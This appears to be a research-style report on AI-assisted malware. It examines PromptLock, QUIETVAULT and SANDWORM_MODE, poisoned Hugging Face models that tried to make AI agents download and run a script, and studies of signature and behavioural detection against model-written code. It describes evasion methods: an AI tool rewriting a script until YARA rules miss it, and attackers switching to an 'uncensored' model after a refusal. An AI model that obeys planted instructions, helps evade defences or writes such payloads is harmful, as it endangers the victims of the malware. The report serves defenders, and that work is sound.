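PromptLock turned out to be an academic prototype, Ransomware 3.0, which Raz and colleagues had built at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, where ESET found it. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* states that ESET learned of the origin two days after announcing PromptLock.

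On September 3, ESET added a note to its article, acknowledging that the university's prototype "closely resembles" the samples. ESET took this as support for its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It did not withdraw its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, as Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) also reports. That claim holds only if a prototype that never threatened anyone counts as ransomware. Even then, it held for only a few weeks, until SentinelLABS published its findings on MalTerminal. That malware could also request ransomware and was probably almost two years older.

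In November 2025, after the correction, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed PromptLock among five examples of malware with new AI capabilities that it had detected that year. It labeled PromptLock experimental and a proof of concept but didn't mention that it came from a university. Anyone using the list to count criminal cases would therefore have included an academic experiment.

Calling PromptLock "local" also misled readers. PromptLock only sent requests to an address, which could belong to the victim's computer or to a server elsewhere. It contained no model and didn't download one. ESET's press release described the model as "locally accessible" and reached through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* likewise describes a program that connects to freely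 available models through APIs.

If "local" means on the victim's machine, a defender might look for a 10-gigabyte download, which takes more than 13 minutes at 100 megabits per second, or for a heavy load on an ordinary office computer. If the model is on the attacker's server, the defender would find neither on the victim's machine, only the connection to that server.

The distinction also affects the argument about releasing model weights. PromptLock is good evidence that an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own server doesn't need a model provider, but much weaker evidence that malware can carry a capable model with it and run it on whatever computer it infects.

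### QUIETVAULT and the victim's own AI tools

Google Threat Intelligence Group lists QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer that searched for secrets with the victim's own AI tools, as "observed in operations". It mainly targets developers' access tokens for GitHub, where they store code, and npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. It uploads these and any other secrets it finds to a public GitHub page.

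Google's team doesn't name the AI tools or say where their models ran, but hosted models are more likely. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), an August study of attackers' own use of AI, lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini as applications that use cloud-based models and leave logs on the computer. If QUIETVAULT used tools like these, its requests went to a provider under the victim's account. The provider would have had trouble telling the malware from the customer, and blocking the account would have cut off the customer too.

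QUIETVAULT also came with its main payload, the code for stealing tokens, already written. It used an installed AI tool only to extend its search, so it provides no evidence that a local model has written a payload in an attack.

### The nearest thing to a local case

SANDWORM_MODE comes closest to running its model locally. In February 2026, Socket found this self-spreading malware in 19 npm packages, some with names very similar to those of legitimate packages. According to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, it stole passwords and access keys, including keys for nine AI services. It also used stolen npm and GitHub tokens to publish copies of itself through its victims' accounts.

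The code included an engine for rewriting the malware using Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Sonatype's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes this as an attempt to use the infected machine's "own AI runtime". The engine needed Ollama to be installed already, much as the Apparition virus had needed a compiler. The engine was completely disabled in every sample Socket examined, which Socket took as one of several signs that the attackers were still developing the malware.

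SecurityWeek left out this detail. It wrote that the malware "calls a local Ollama instance" to rename variables, rearrange its code and insert decoy code, as if this were happening on infected machines. Someone who read only that article would conclude that malware with a local model was already spreading.

A case from November 2026 involved models that people run on their own computers, so it is easy to confuse with malware that generates its code at runtime. Düzgün (2026) scanned about 3.27 million model repositories on Hugging Face in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* and found five malicious ones. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that two of them hid a Windows trojan in the model file, while the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all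 five, but one of the files was still available through Ollama.

In the main campaign, the attackers later changed the model's settings so that it printed a command for unpacking the trojan. A model on the victim's machine could therefore produce a harmful command, but the attackers had supplied the trojan ready-made. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads. Some may have come from researchers or automated systems, and a download doesn't show that the trojan ever ran.

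Research prototypes have gone further than the attacks on record. The newsletter Import AI describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode that looks for a model already on the victim's computer and uses it to direct the attack, without a control server. Bansal's *Self-Replicating AI Worm Uses Local LLM to Generate Exploits at Runtime* summarises a University of Toronto experiment in which a self-spreading program with a locally hosted open-weight model penetrated 62% of a test network of 33 machines without human help. These projects show that the method can work under favourable conditions, but they are not evidence that criminals use it.

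In at least one real operation, the attacker had a local model available, meaning one that the attacker ran. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exposed server where Google's investigators found data stolen from victims and a set of AI agents called exploit_agent. The agents compared versions of web applications from before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it. The server was connected to "several frontier and local LLMs", but Markovic doesn't report which model wrote which attack.

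### What changed between Google's reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group published five reports on the misuse of AI between November 2025 and November 2026. They are the closest thing to a continuous record, and their tone became much more urgent over the year.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group called malware that uses a model while running "nascent". It classed three of its five examples as in use by attackers and two as experimental. Of the three in use, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT consulted a model. FRUITSHELL didn't, but it contained text meant to confuse security products that use one. In February 2026, Google added HONESTCUE but had seen no government-backed group make a breakthrough that changed the overall threat.

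By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Attackers finished much of this work in advance. Groups with suspected links to Russia used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless, model-generated filler code to disguise them. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Both programs shipped with this code already in place, so ordinary signatures could still match them.

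The autumn reports concentrate on agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its September report *From Prompting to Autonomy*. Townsend (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* as a warning that criminals and governments increasingly automate their attacks. In November, the group wrote of agents crossing "a significant threshold".

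In Markovic's account of the November findings, attackers were using freely available tools designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems. The FBI had issued an alert about one such tool, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and others. Google also reported 22 exploits for previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That figure covers all such exploits, whether or not they involved AI.

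Attacks are therefore using more AI, but mostly on the attacker's side of the connection. An agent on the attacker's server can use a strong model, try again when its code fails, and run regardless of the victim's hardware. According to Google's team, the tools are currently built more for speed than stealth, and they leave traces in network traffic and code that help defenders catch them. Malware that carries its instructions to the victim's machine and generates its payload there still accounts for few of the recorded cases, and most of those are experimental.

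### How common is it?

The companies that publish these cases also sell protection against them, and claiming a "first" brings them attention. These firsts overlap. ESET claims the first known AI-powered ransomware, while *Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack* (Velasco, 2026) credits the security firm Sysdig with another first in July 2026. In November 2025, Google's team announced that it had identified malware that uses a model during execution "for the first time", although CERT-UA had reported one of Google's two examples in July and SentinelLABS had published on MalTerminal in September. Each claim is defensible when read with its qualifiers, but headlines tend to drop them.

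Google has a further interest because it operates Gemini, the model that several of these programs used. In its reports, Google repeatedly mentions that it disabled the attackers' accounts and improved Gemini's safeguards.

The technical details in these publications are more reliable, partly because they often weaken the headline claims. Talos disclosed the placeholder keys in CLOSEDQUORUM, Google reported the disabled function in PROMPTFLUX, and Socket reported the disabled engine in SANDWORM_MODE. None of the three companies had a commercial reason to invent these details.

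PROMPTSTEAL is the only program in the table that attackers used to run model-written commands on victims' computers. It used a hosted model, so the table has no such case with a local one. If we include unfinished malware but exclude BlackMamba and PromptLock, which researchers built, four programs were designed to get code from a hosted model (MalTerminal, PROMPTSTEAL, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE) and one from a local model (SANDWORM_MODE). Five programs are too few to reliably estimate the ratio of hosted to local cases.

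Investigators are also more likely to find malware that uses a hosted model. Google can see how people use Gemini, which PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY all relied on. SentinelLABS searched for access keys, which a program with a local model may not need. Biasini's study draws on logs that cloud-based AI tools left on attackers' computers, so it would miss an attacker who used only local models and kept no such logs.

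Activity on the victim's machine can be hard to recognise too. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes an attempt to write detection rules for SANDWORM_MODE. The malware's check for AI software looked the same as the routine checks that many development tools make. The small number of sightings therefore doesn't prove that local use is rare.

The bias has limits. Socket found the disabled engine by reading SANDWORM_MODE's code, and ESET found PromptLock in uploaded samples, so neither relied on a model provider's records. The search toolkit that Fetterman presents has up to 24 filters, including the one for local model software, and Talos plans to publish more of what it has found. If malware that calls Ollama by name were common, searches like this should find more of it. They are less likely to reveal a model on the attacker's own server, because the malware may contain only an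 unfamiliar address.

Attackers' choices also suggest that local use is still rare. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an illicit supply chain that registers accounts automatically and resells anonymous access to the best hosted models. It also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones. Attackers wouldn't go to this trouble if local models served them equally well. Biasini also found that the safeguards on hosted models stopped few of the people in the logs, which removes one of the main reasons to switch to local models.

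Malware that has a model write its payload on the victim's machine is thus probably rare as of December 2026, not just rarely detected. It could become more common if providers get better at refusing and blocking attackers, or if small models improve enough that attackers lose little by using them. Biasini describes one attacker who had already given up on a restricted model and switched to an "uncensored" version, which completed the task.

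## How much does model-written code vary, and can signatures still match it?

When a strong hosted model writes the same program a hundred times, the scripts differ considerably in structure. In the most detailed measurement so far, one to three short signatures still matched every version of each part of the program. But the researchers chose those signatures after seeing all the scripts, and a signature works much less well when an attacker knows it and can write the next version to avoid it. With small local models, getting code that works has so far been harder than getting code that varies.

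### Two hundred versions of one program

For *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic, write a data-stealing program in Lua 200 times. The first three of the program's four parts found files, encrypted them and sent them to a server, and the fourth ran the others in order. Separate instances of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, and an ordinary program tested the fourth by comparing each file the server received with the original. The researchers sent failed scripts back to the model for repair. Everything ran in an isolated environment with dummy files and a server on the same machine.

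All 200 programs therefore worked, so broken code can't explain the differences between them. The test differs in this respect from an attack that generates code at runtime, where the malware may run the first code the model returns, whether or not it works.

For half of the runs, the researchers gave the model only a description of the task. For the other half, they also told it to make the program different from earlier versions. The added instruction made failures more common, with 63 of 100 programs needing no retries, compared with 79 of 100 without it.

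The researchers measured the differences in two ways, starting with structure. Software can represent code as a tree. For the line a = b + c, the assignment is at the top, with a and the addition below it, and b and c below the addition, for five nodes in total. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into another, where each change adds, removes or relabels a node. Turning a = b + c into a = b − c takes one change. Turning it into a = b + c + d takes two, because the tree gains a second addition and the d, for seven nodes in total. The researchers divided the distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree, so identical trees score 0 and these examples score 1/5 = 0.2 and 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

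The second measure is supposed to reflect what the code does. A separate model, UniXcoder, converts each script into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and scripts with similar functions tend to get similar embeddings. Each embedding can be treated as a direction in space, and the distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96 and a distance of 0.04. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be at right angles, so their distance would be 1.

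The table gives the average distance between two versions of the same part.

| Part of the program | Structure, task only | Structure, told to differ | Embedding, task only | Embedding, told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.347 | 0.376 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting them | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Sending them | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
| Running the other parts | 0.085 | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.144 |

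Two versions of the file-finding part differed by about a third of their structure on average, even when the model wasn't asked for variety. The encryption part varied most, with a maximum distance of 0.70. But much of this variety was in the details. Of the 100 encryption scripts that the model wrote from the task description alone, 89 used the same general type of cipher. All 100 sending scripts used the same network protocol, encoding and ten-second timeout.

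The instruction to differ had little effect on the average structure of the first three parts. It had a large effect on the fourth, partly because that script varied little without it. The researchers had prescribed much of that script, including its status messages and a 0.2-second pause between files. In the sending part, the embedding distance fell, which the researchers attribute to the model's choices converging in other respects. With the instruction, 92 of the 100 scripts used the same encoding, and 99 sent the data in chunks.

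### The same habit in harmless code

Models also reuse familiar solutions when they write harmless code. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) had 24 models solve 1,000 programming-contest problems, with 50 attempts at each. It compared how many different approaches the models' solutions and people's solutions each contained, ignoring variable names and layout.

The researchers used the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. In the simplest case, solutions in the same group are identical and solutions in different groups have nothing in common. The score is then exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each group's share of the solutions. Fifty solutions split evenly between two groups score 2, while a 49-to-1 split scores about 1.1. Real solutions partly overlap, so the researchers used a model to estimate how similar each pair was and calculated the score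 from those estimates.

The human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, about a third as much, although the model sets had roughly twice as many solutions per problem as the human sets. The models also tended to use whichever approach was more popular among people, with a correlation of about 0.70.

A hundred model-written scripts may use only a few approaches, which should help a detector that examines how a program works. But signatures match text, and two scripts can follow the same approach without sharing a distinctive line.

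### Few signatures for many scripts

One signature can match two otherwise dissimilar scripts if they share a distinctive passage. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* looked for such passages by splitting the scripts into tokens (individual names, numbers and symbols) and collecting every sequence of one to ten tokens. It discarded sequences that consisted entirely of Lua's own vocabulary, because harmless Lua scripts contain those too.

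They then picked the sequence that occurred in the most scripts, followed by the one that occurred in the most scripts not yet covered, and so on until they had covered all 100. For example, if sequence A occurs in scripts 1 to 7 out of ten, sequence B in 5 to 9 and sequence C in 8 to 10, the procedure picks A and then C, and needs two signatures.

For the sending part and the part that ran the others, one signature matched all 100 scripts, regardless of the signature's length or whether the model was told to vary the code. No part needed more than three signatures. The encryption scripts needed three when the model had only the task description and two when it was also told to vary the code, even though those scripts varied more in structure. Average structural distance is evidently a poor guide to how many signatures are needed.

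Most of the matching passages were names of files and functions that the parts of the program used to call each other. The task description specified these names, and the model kept them while rewriting the code around them. The researchers call the variation "wide but shallow".

Other static methods gave less encouraging results. Security firms use clustering software to sort new samples into groups that can share a signature or an analyst's report. When the researchers clustered the deliberately varied scripts by structure, 88% to 93% of the scripts for three of the four parts didn't fit into any group. Clustering by embedding put all the scripts for three of the parts into a single group. The researchers consider this a problem because a tool based on embeddings couldn't tell the variants apart. It might help a defender who wants to recognise the whole family, as long as harmless scripts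 fall outside the group, but the study didn't include any harmless scripts.

Their absence matters for the signatures too. Leaving out Lua's own vocabulary removes the most obvious false matches, but a sequence of one or two tokens may still occur in legitimate software.

The researchers also selected the signatures from the same 100 scripts that they then counted as detected, an advantage no defender has in practice. If they had fixed a signature beforehand and it had matched all of 100 new scripts, they could have been about 95% confident that it would miss no more than 3% of further ones, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Selecting the best of many candidates afterward doesn't justify that confidence. The researchers suggest that an analyst could derive a rule for the whole family from one captured script. But an analyst with one script doesn't know which passages will recur, and the researchers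 didn't test how well anyone could guess.

The guess might have been easy in this experiment because the researchers chose the fixed names. Their testing software needed each function to have a set name and return a set kind of result. The experiment shows that the model followed those instructions reliably, but it doesn't show that scripts will share passages when the task doesn't require it.

If malware carries the same instructions to every victim, any names those instructions specify will recur in the generated code. Defenders can search the malware's own file for those names, whereas a signature for the generated script works only if a scanner receives the script, for instance through AMSI.

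Because the study was purely static, it also can't show whether the scripts would have behaved differently.

### Rules that failed on the next version

In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork (2026) were much more pessimistic about signatures. They tested rules in YARA, a widely used language for writing signatures. A YARA rule contains text or bytes to look for and a condition for how many must be present.

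For example, *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) gives a joke rule for a "Time-Wasting Virus". The rule matches any file that contains "I'll fix it later", "Just one more coffee" or part of the address of a video site. A file with "I will fix it later" instead wouldn't match unless the rule also listed that wording.

The Cork researchers used an AI coding tool to write a short script that packed up a test folder and sent it to a server on the same computer. The tool also wrote YARA rules that detected the script. It then repeatedly rewrote the script to evade the current rules and updated the rules to detect the new version. All six rewrites evaded the existing rules, and every update restored detection.

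The study tested weak rules. Roedig and colleagues acknowledge that the rules were very narrow and that a person would probably have tried to make them more general. The coding tool also may not have used the programs that help analysts write rules by drawing on large collections of harmless and malicious files. Because the study used only one original script and one coding tool, it can't show how often a good rule would fail.

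The two studies disagree mostly because one fixed the scripts first and the other fixed the signatures first. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* chose its signatures with all the scripts already available, which is close to the best case for a defender. In Cork, the tool had access to the existing rules when it wrote each new script, which is close to the worst case.

The two sets of results look more alike if we compare them at the same stage, before an attacker knows the rules or signatures. The Cork rules detected the scripts the tool had written them for, just as the Lua signatures matched the scripts the researchers had selected them from. No one tested the Lua signatures against an attacker who knew them, and a person could easily have changed some of the names the signatures relied on.

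Like the Cork tool, an attacker who prepares variants in advance has time to test each one against known rules and discard those that match. Code that a model writes on the victim's machine has usually not been tested this way. It may avoid a signature because it is new, but it could also contain a passage that an existing rule matches.

The Cork team also ran all seven scripts under strace, which records a program's system calls on Linux, and Falco, which checks such events against rules and raises alerts. Every script read the test folder and opened a network connection, and Falco reported both each time, even though different versions used different programs to send the data. Scrambling the folder's name in the script made no difference, because the script had to give the operating system the real name to open the folder.

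This supports behavioural detection, but less strongly than the contrast with YARA suggests. The researchers wrote one Falco rule for the exact folder and another for the exact server address and port, and the task required every script to use that folder and that server. Like the Lua signatures, the behavioural rules had the advantage of looking for things the experiment held constant. A real defender can list sensitive folders in advance but is unlikely to know the attacker's server.

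The study also didn't measure false alarms, such as those from backup programs. Falco evaluates each event separately, so on its own it couldn't restrict the alert to programs that read the folder and then connected. Roedig and colleagues note that doing so requires additional software to link the events.

### Signatures in ordinary use

Defenders usually work between these two extremes. They have several samples of a malware family and want a rule that will match the next sample without matching anything harmless. *AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies software that writes such rules automatically by looking for byte sequences that are common within a group of malicious files and rare in harmless ones. The paper tests the software on about 71,000 malicious and 22,000 harmless Windows files, which an antivirus company collected over eight years in the United States, Brazil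 and Japan.

The results depended heavily on how similar the files in each group were. When the researchers grouped files with similar bytes, the rules wrongly matched 0.2% to 1.2% of the harmless files, depending on the software's version and settings. When they grouped files by the family names that antivirus companies had given them, the groups were larger and more mixed, and the rules wrongly matched 3% to 54% of the harmless files. A rule written to cover dissimilar files can therefore match too many harmless ones to be usable on a working computer.

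Ninan and colleagues also found that rules matched a smaller share of a group, on average, as groups became larger and more diverse. They left out files that had no similar companion, because the software needs a recurring pattern. A human analyst has to examine any file that clustering leaves ungrouped. If model-written scripts end up ungrouped as often as the structural clustering of the Lua scripts suggests, analysts could have far more files to examine.

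These percentages come from ordinary Windows programs, so they can't be applied to scripts written by a language model. They still show why the lack of a test on harmless files is a serious gap in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*.

Organisations without their own analysts often rely on rules that others share, and many of these rules are old. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public GitHub repositories. Half of the repositories had gone at least 782 days without a change. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its adoption in another repository was 4.2 years.

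The rules were formally well written, with an average quality score of 99.4 out of 100. But when the researchers ran them on 4,026 malicious and 2,000 harmless files, they found many false alarms and low detection rates. Commercial products may do considerably better than these free rules, many of which are copies of one another. Still, a rule that takes years to reach an organisation won't help much against a script that a model wrote that morning, unless the script contains older material that the rule matches.

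### Can small models do the same?

Claude Opus 4.6 is a hosted model, so its results are weak evidence about malware that must run without a provider. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* also tested seven local models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the file-finding part alone. The five models with fewer than 500 million parameters never produced a working script in 19,771 attempts. A model with about 500 million parameters succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%.

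At that rate, an attacker would need about 20 attempts on average to get one working script for one part of the program. Each attempt takes time and computing power, and the attacker also needs a way to tell which script works.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scripts scored as more varied than those of Claude Opus 4.6, but the scores are not good evidence that a small model can produce a wide range of working code. The average structural distance was 0.452 and the average embedding distance 0.416, both higher than any average in the table above. The researchers attribute the higher averages to errors such as stray sentences in the middle of the code, calls to functions that don't exist and blocks that never close. But they also describe the 126 scripts as functional, and a Lua script with an unclosed block would not run at all. Either the measurements included failed scripts or the tests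 passed some faulty ones.

The 5.1% figure isn't necessarily a ceiling either. In October 2026, the same team (Hortea and colleagues) published a broader test of models in this size range on two narrow tasks. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters still almost always failed. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked reliably on both tasks, and only under favourable conditions. The researchers concluded that such models are not yet reliable enough to replace hand-written malware. They tested whether the code worked, but not how much the working scripts differed or whether security software would detect them.

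Neither study tested a local model with more than 1.5 billion parameters, although many personal computers can run larger ones. Other researchers have used larger local models for different purposes. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model, which completed 10.9% of its tasks, mainly by choosing actions. Raz and colleagues had models with 20 and 120 billion parameters write the code for their ransomware prototype.

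The closest evidence on variety comes from the harmless contest problems. Of the 24 models that Jangra and Muresan tested, 22 were open-weight, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. All 22 produced less varied solutions than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some were reasonably competent. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, solved 31.4% of the problems it attempted, and the smallest Gemma 4 model solved 44.7%. A small model may therefore write usable code much more often than the tests of models below 1.5 billion parameters suggest, but still rely on a limited set of approaches. It is unknown how many signatures it would take to match that code.

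## Does behavioural detection still work when a model writes the code?

Behavioural detection should still catch model-written ransomware that encrypts many files, because the files change in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. It has more trouble with ransomware that encrypts only a few. Ransomware 3.0, the university prototype that ESET named PromptLock, selects its targets, and its developers concluded that such malware leaves little trace. But they recorded only one run in detail, and some hand-written ransomware already escaped detection in 2016 by encrypting few files.

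### From required actions to indicators

*SA-DRL* (2026), a paper on ransomware detection, argues that a program's behaviour is harder to disguise than its bytes, because ransomware has to find files, read them and replace them with encrypted versions. If the attacker also wants to threaten to publish the files, the program has to send copies out.

Three research groups built detectors on this idea in 2016. *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, by Scaife, Carter and colleagues, presented CryptoDrop, which monitors the user's documents and largely ignores what the program changing them looks like. Its three main indicators are a change of file type (for example, a file no longer begins like a PDF), a loss of similarity to the file's earlier version, and a rise in entropy. CryptoDrop measures similarity with a hash that stays similar when a file changes only a little.

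Entropy measures how evenly data uses the 256 possible byte values. If *p* is the share of bytes with a given value, the entropy is Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*), summed over all values. A file with only four characters, in equal numbers, scores 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2, and a file that uses all 256 values equally scores the maximum of 8. Encrypted data comes close to 8, but so do compressed files, including modern Word documents. CryptoDrop therefore compares the entropy of the data a program writes with the entropy of the data it has read.

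Each suspicious action adds to the program's score. When the score reaches a threshold, CryptoDrop suspends the program's disk access and asks the user whether to let it continue. If all three main indicators appear together, CryptoDrop raises the score sharply and lowers the threshold.

To test CryptoDrop, Scaife and colleagues collected 2,663 samples labelled as ransomware, but only 492 of them, from 14 families, actually attacked files. They ran these on a virtual machine with 5,099 documents. CryptoDrop detected all 492, after a median loss of 10 files and a maximum of 33. The median loss was 29 files for the CTB-Locker family, because it attacked the smallest files first and CryptoDrop's similarity hash doesn't work on files under 512 bytes. When the researchers removed those files and ran one CTB-Locker sample again, it encrypted seven files before CryptoDrop stopped it.

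PoshCoder, a script, was the sample most relevant to model-written code. Only 8 of 57 antivirus products recognised it, and two of those missed it after a single character was added. CryptoDrop, a behavioural detector, stopped PoshCoder after 11 files, about the same as for ordinary ransomware.

*UNVEIL* (Kharraz, Arshad and colleagues) describes a sandbox that creates a new set of realistic documents for each sample and records how the sample reads, writes and deletes them. Harmless programs also overwrite files, as when someone saves a presentation, but ransomware repeats the same sequence of operations on one file after another. The sandbox also compares screenshots to find ransomware that locks the screen.

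The third system, *ShieldFS* (Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues, 2016), combines detection with automatic backup. The researchers recorded about a month of normal use on 11 volunteers' computers, which produced 1.7 billion file requests from 2,245 applications. They then trained ShieldFS to distinguish this activity from ransomware by features such as the share of files a program reads, writes or renames. While ShieldFS is still classifying a program, it keeps copies of the files the program changes.

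| System | Samples | Detected | Files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoDrop | 492 working ransomware samples | All 492 | Median 10, maximum 33 |
| UNVEIL | 148,223 malware samples of all kinds | 13,637 flagged as ransomware, with no false alarms found | Not measured, because it analyses samples in a sandbox |
| ShieldFS | 305 ransomware samples that it had not seen in training | 298 | None permanently; it restored all 97,256 affected files |

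The seven samples that ShieldFS missed had been inactive for most of the test and encrypted fewer than 30 files each. The researchers could still recover those files from the copies.

### Newer detectors

Ransomware has changed since 2016. In *DEFEAT*, Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 67 families and found that about 44% used more than one file to encrypt a single document. Such ransomware may read the original, write an encrypted copy to a new file and then delete the original. A detector that follows each file separately records only ordinary operations.

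DEFEAT groups the events that belong to the same document and then classifies each group. It was right in 99.2% of cases, compared with 91.6% to 92.6% for UNVEIL and two other detectors on the same data. Ahmed and colleagues say it can recognise an attack from the first encrypted file. In their tests, however, they recorded events while the ransomware was running and analysed the stored logs later, so the result doesn't show that DEFEAT could have stopped an attack in time.

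One test of DEFEAT is directly relevant to model-written code, whose steps may come in a different order each time. The researchers took the recorded activity of 86 samples, shuffled the operations and inserted extra ones, but left the steps that encryption requires in place. DEFEAT still classified about 94% of the groups correctly. However, the researchers did the shuffling themselves, and a model might vary the code in other ways, such as by using different tools.

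Two other recent systems did stop ransomware while it was running. *ranDecepter* (2025) intercepts a suspicious program's attempts to overwrite or delete files and falsely reports that they succeeded, so the originals survive. In tests on 1,134 samples from 30 families, it recognised 204 by the file extensions they used, before they did any damage, and stopped another 895 without losing a file. It lost an average of seven files to some of the others. *SHIELD* (2025) monitors changes to disk blocks, the small units in which a disk stores data, and halts all writing when the pattern resembles ransomware. For all ten families absent from its training data, it did so before the damage was widespread.

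These tests used conventional ransomware, so they show that the actions ransomware must take are still recognisable but provide no direct evidence about model-written code. The university prototype is the main source of that evidence.

### How well Ransomware 3.0 worked

Raz and colleagues tested their prototype in three simulated environments: a Windows personal computer, a company's Linux server and an industrial controller built from a Raspberry Pi. For each environment, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files. Each set included ten sensitive files, such as tax returns or passwords. The program prompted a model to write a script for each step, ran the script, and prompted the model to check the result. If the script had failed, the model could try again.

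They used two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each step succeeded on the personal computer, the server and the controller, in that order.

| Step | 20B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|
| Collect system details | 100, 90, 90 | 100, 100, 100 |
| List files | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
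| Pick out sensitive files | 70, 70, 70 | 100, 90, 100 |
| Read their contents | 90, 100, 90 | 20, 10, 40 |
| Choose a type of attack | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Send copies out (personal computer) | 50 | 70 |
| Encrypt files (server) | 80 | 90 |
| Destroy files (controller) | 90 | 100 |
| Write a ransom note | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The 120B model did badly at reading file contents mainly because it often refused. The remaining figures are high, but each seems to come from only ten runs, so one more failure would lower it by ten points. They also aren't entirely consistent, because Raz and colleagues report an overall success rate of 65% for sending copies out, but 50% and 70% average 60%.

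The results for identifying sensitive files are harder to reconcile. A run was supposed to count as a success only if the model found all ten files, and the 120B model reportedly succeeded in every run on the controller, but by a separate count it found only 48% of the controller's sensitive files. Across all environments, the 20B model found 63% and the 120B model 69%. These percentages are probably a better guide than the success rate to how many sensitive files an attack would hit.

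A script could also count as successful without encrypting files as intended. The 20B model produced working encryption scripts in eight runs, but only one implemented the requested cipher correctly. The other seven contained small errors, such as putting bytes in the wrong order. Raz and colleagues expect that an attacker could usually adapt the decryption program to these errors, but that in rare cases the encryption might be weak or impossible to reverse. The 120B model always implemented the cipher correctly, and the researchers concluded that encryption requires a model of about that size. Its parameters take up about 65 gigabytes, so it wouldn't run on an ordinary office computer.

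These errors probably make little difference to a detector, because a faulty cipher can still turn a readable document into something that looks random, which would trigger CryptoDrop's indicators. They may leave the victim worse off, though, since paying the ransom might not bring the files back.

### Does such malware leave little trace?

Raz and colleagues argue that their prototype could go unnoticed because it shows none of the classic signs of ransomware, such as long series of reads and writes or unusual processor load. Their evidence is one run on the simulated server with the 120B model, in which the prototype identified nine of the ten sensitive files and encrypted all nine. A sandbox recorded system calls, disk activity, network traffic and the processor's performance counters. Disk activity stayed low except for a few spikes, and network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second.

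The recording includes calls that opened and read files but none that wrote to them, even though the program had just overwritten nine files. Raz and colleagues acknowledge that the system calls missed the overwriting. They plotted only the 15 most frequent calls, and nine small files may not have produced enough writes to make the list. Security software that logs every change to a document would record those writes however few there were. The run therefore can't show that the overwriting was invisible to a defender, only that this plot didn't capture it.

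The researchers didn't test the prototype against a commercial EDR product, and they left EDR evasion techniques out of their study, so the results don't show whether such a product would have raised an alert. They also reported no comparison with a hand-written program encrypting the same nine files, which would have left a small footprint too.

The model also ran on another machine, a server with two large graphics processors, so the sandbox recorded the prototype's requests to the model but not the code generation itself. If the model had run on the victim's computer, that work would have been part of the footprint.

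Even this run left some signs. Disk activity rose when the prototype listed the files, and network traffic coincided with its requests to the model. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, later ran a similar program on a simulated file share with 288 files. They identified seven phases of the attack in the program's log and found matching changes in network, disk and system activity. A defender wouldn't have that log but could record the activity.

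### Few files or generated code?

The prototype's small footprint could come from attacking only nine files or from having a model write its code. A defender needs to know which one matters, because a hand-written program can also attack that few files, and a model can write a script that encrypts everything.

| | Many files | Few files |
|---|---|---|
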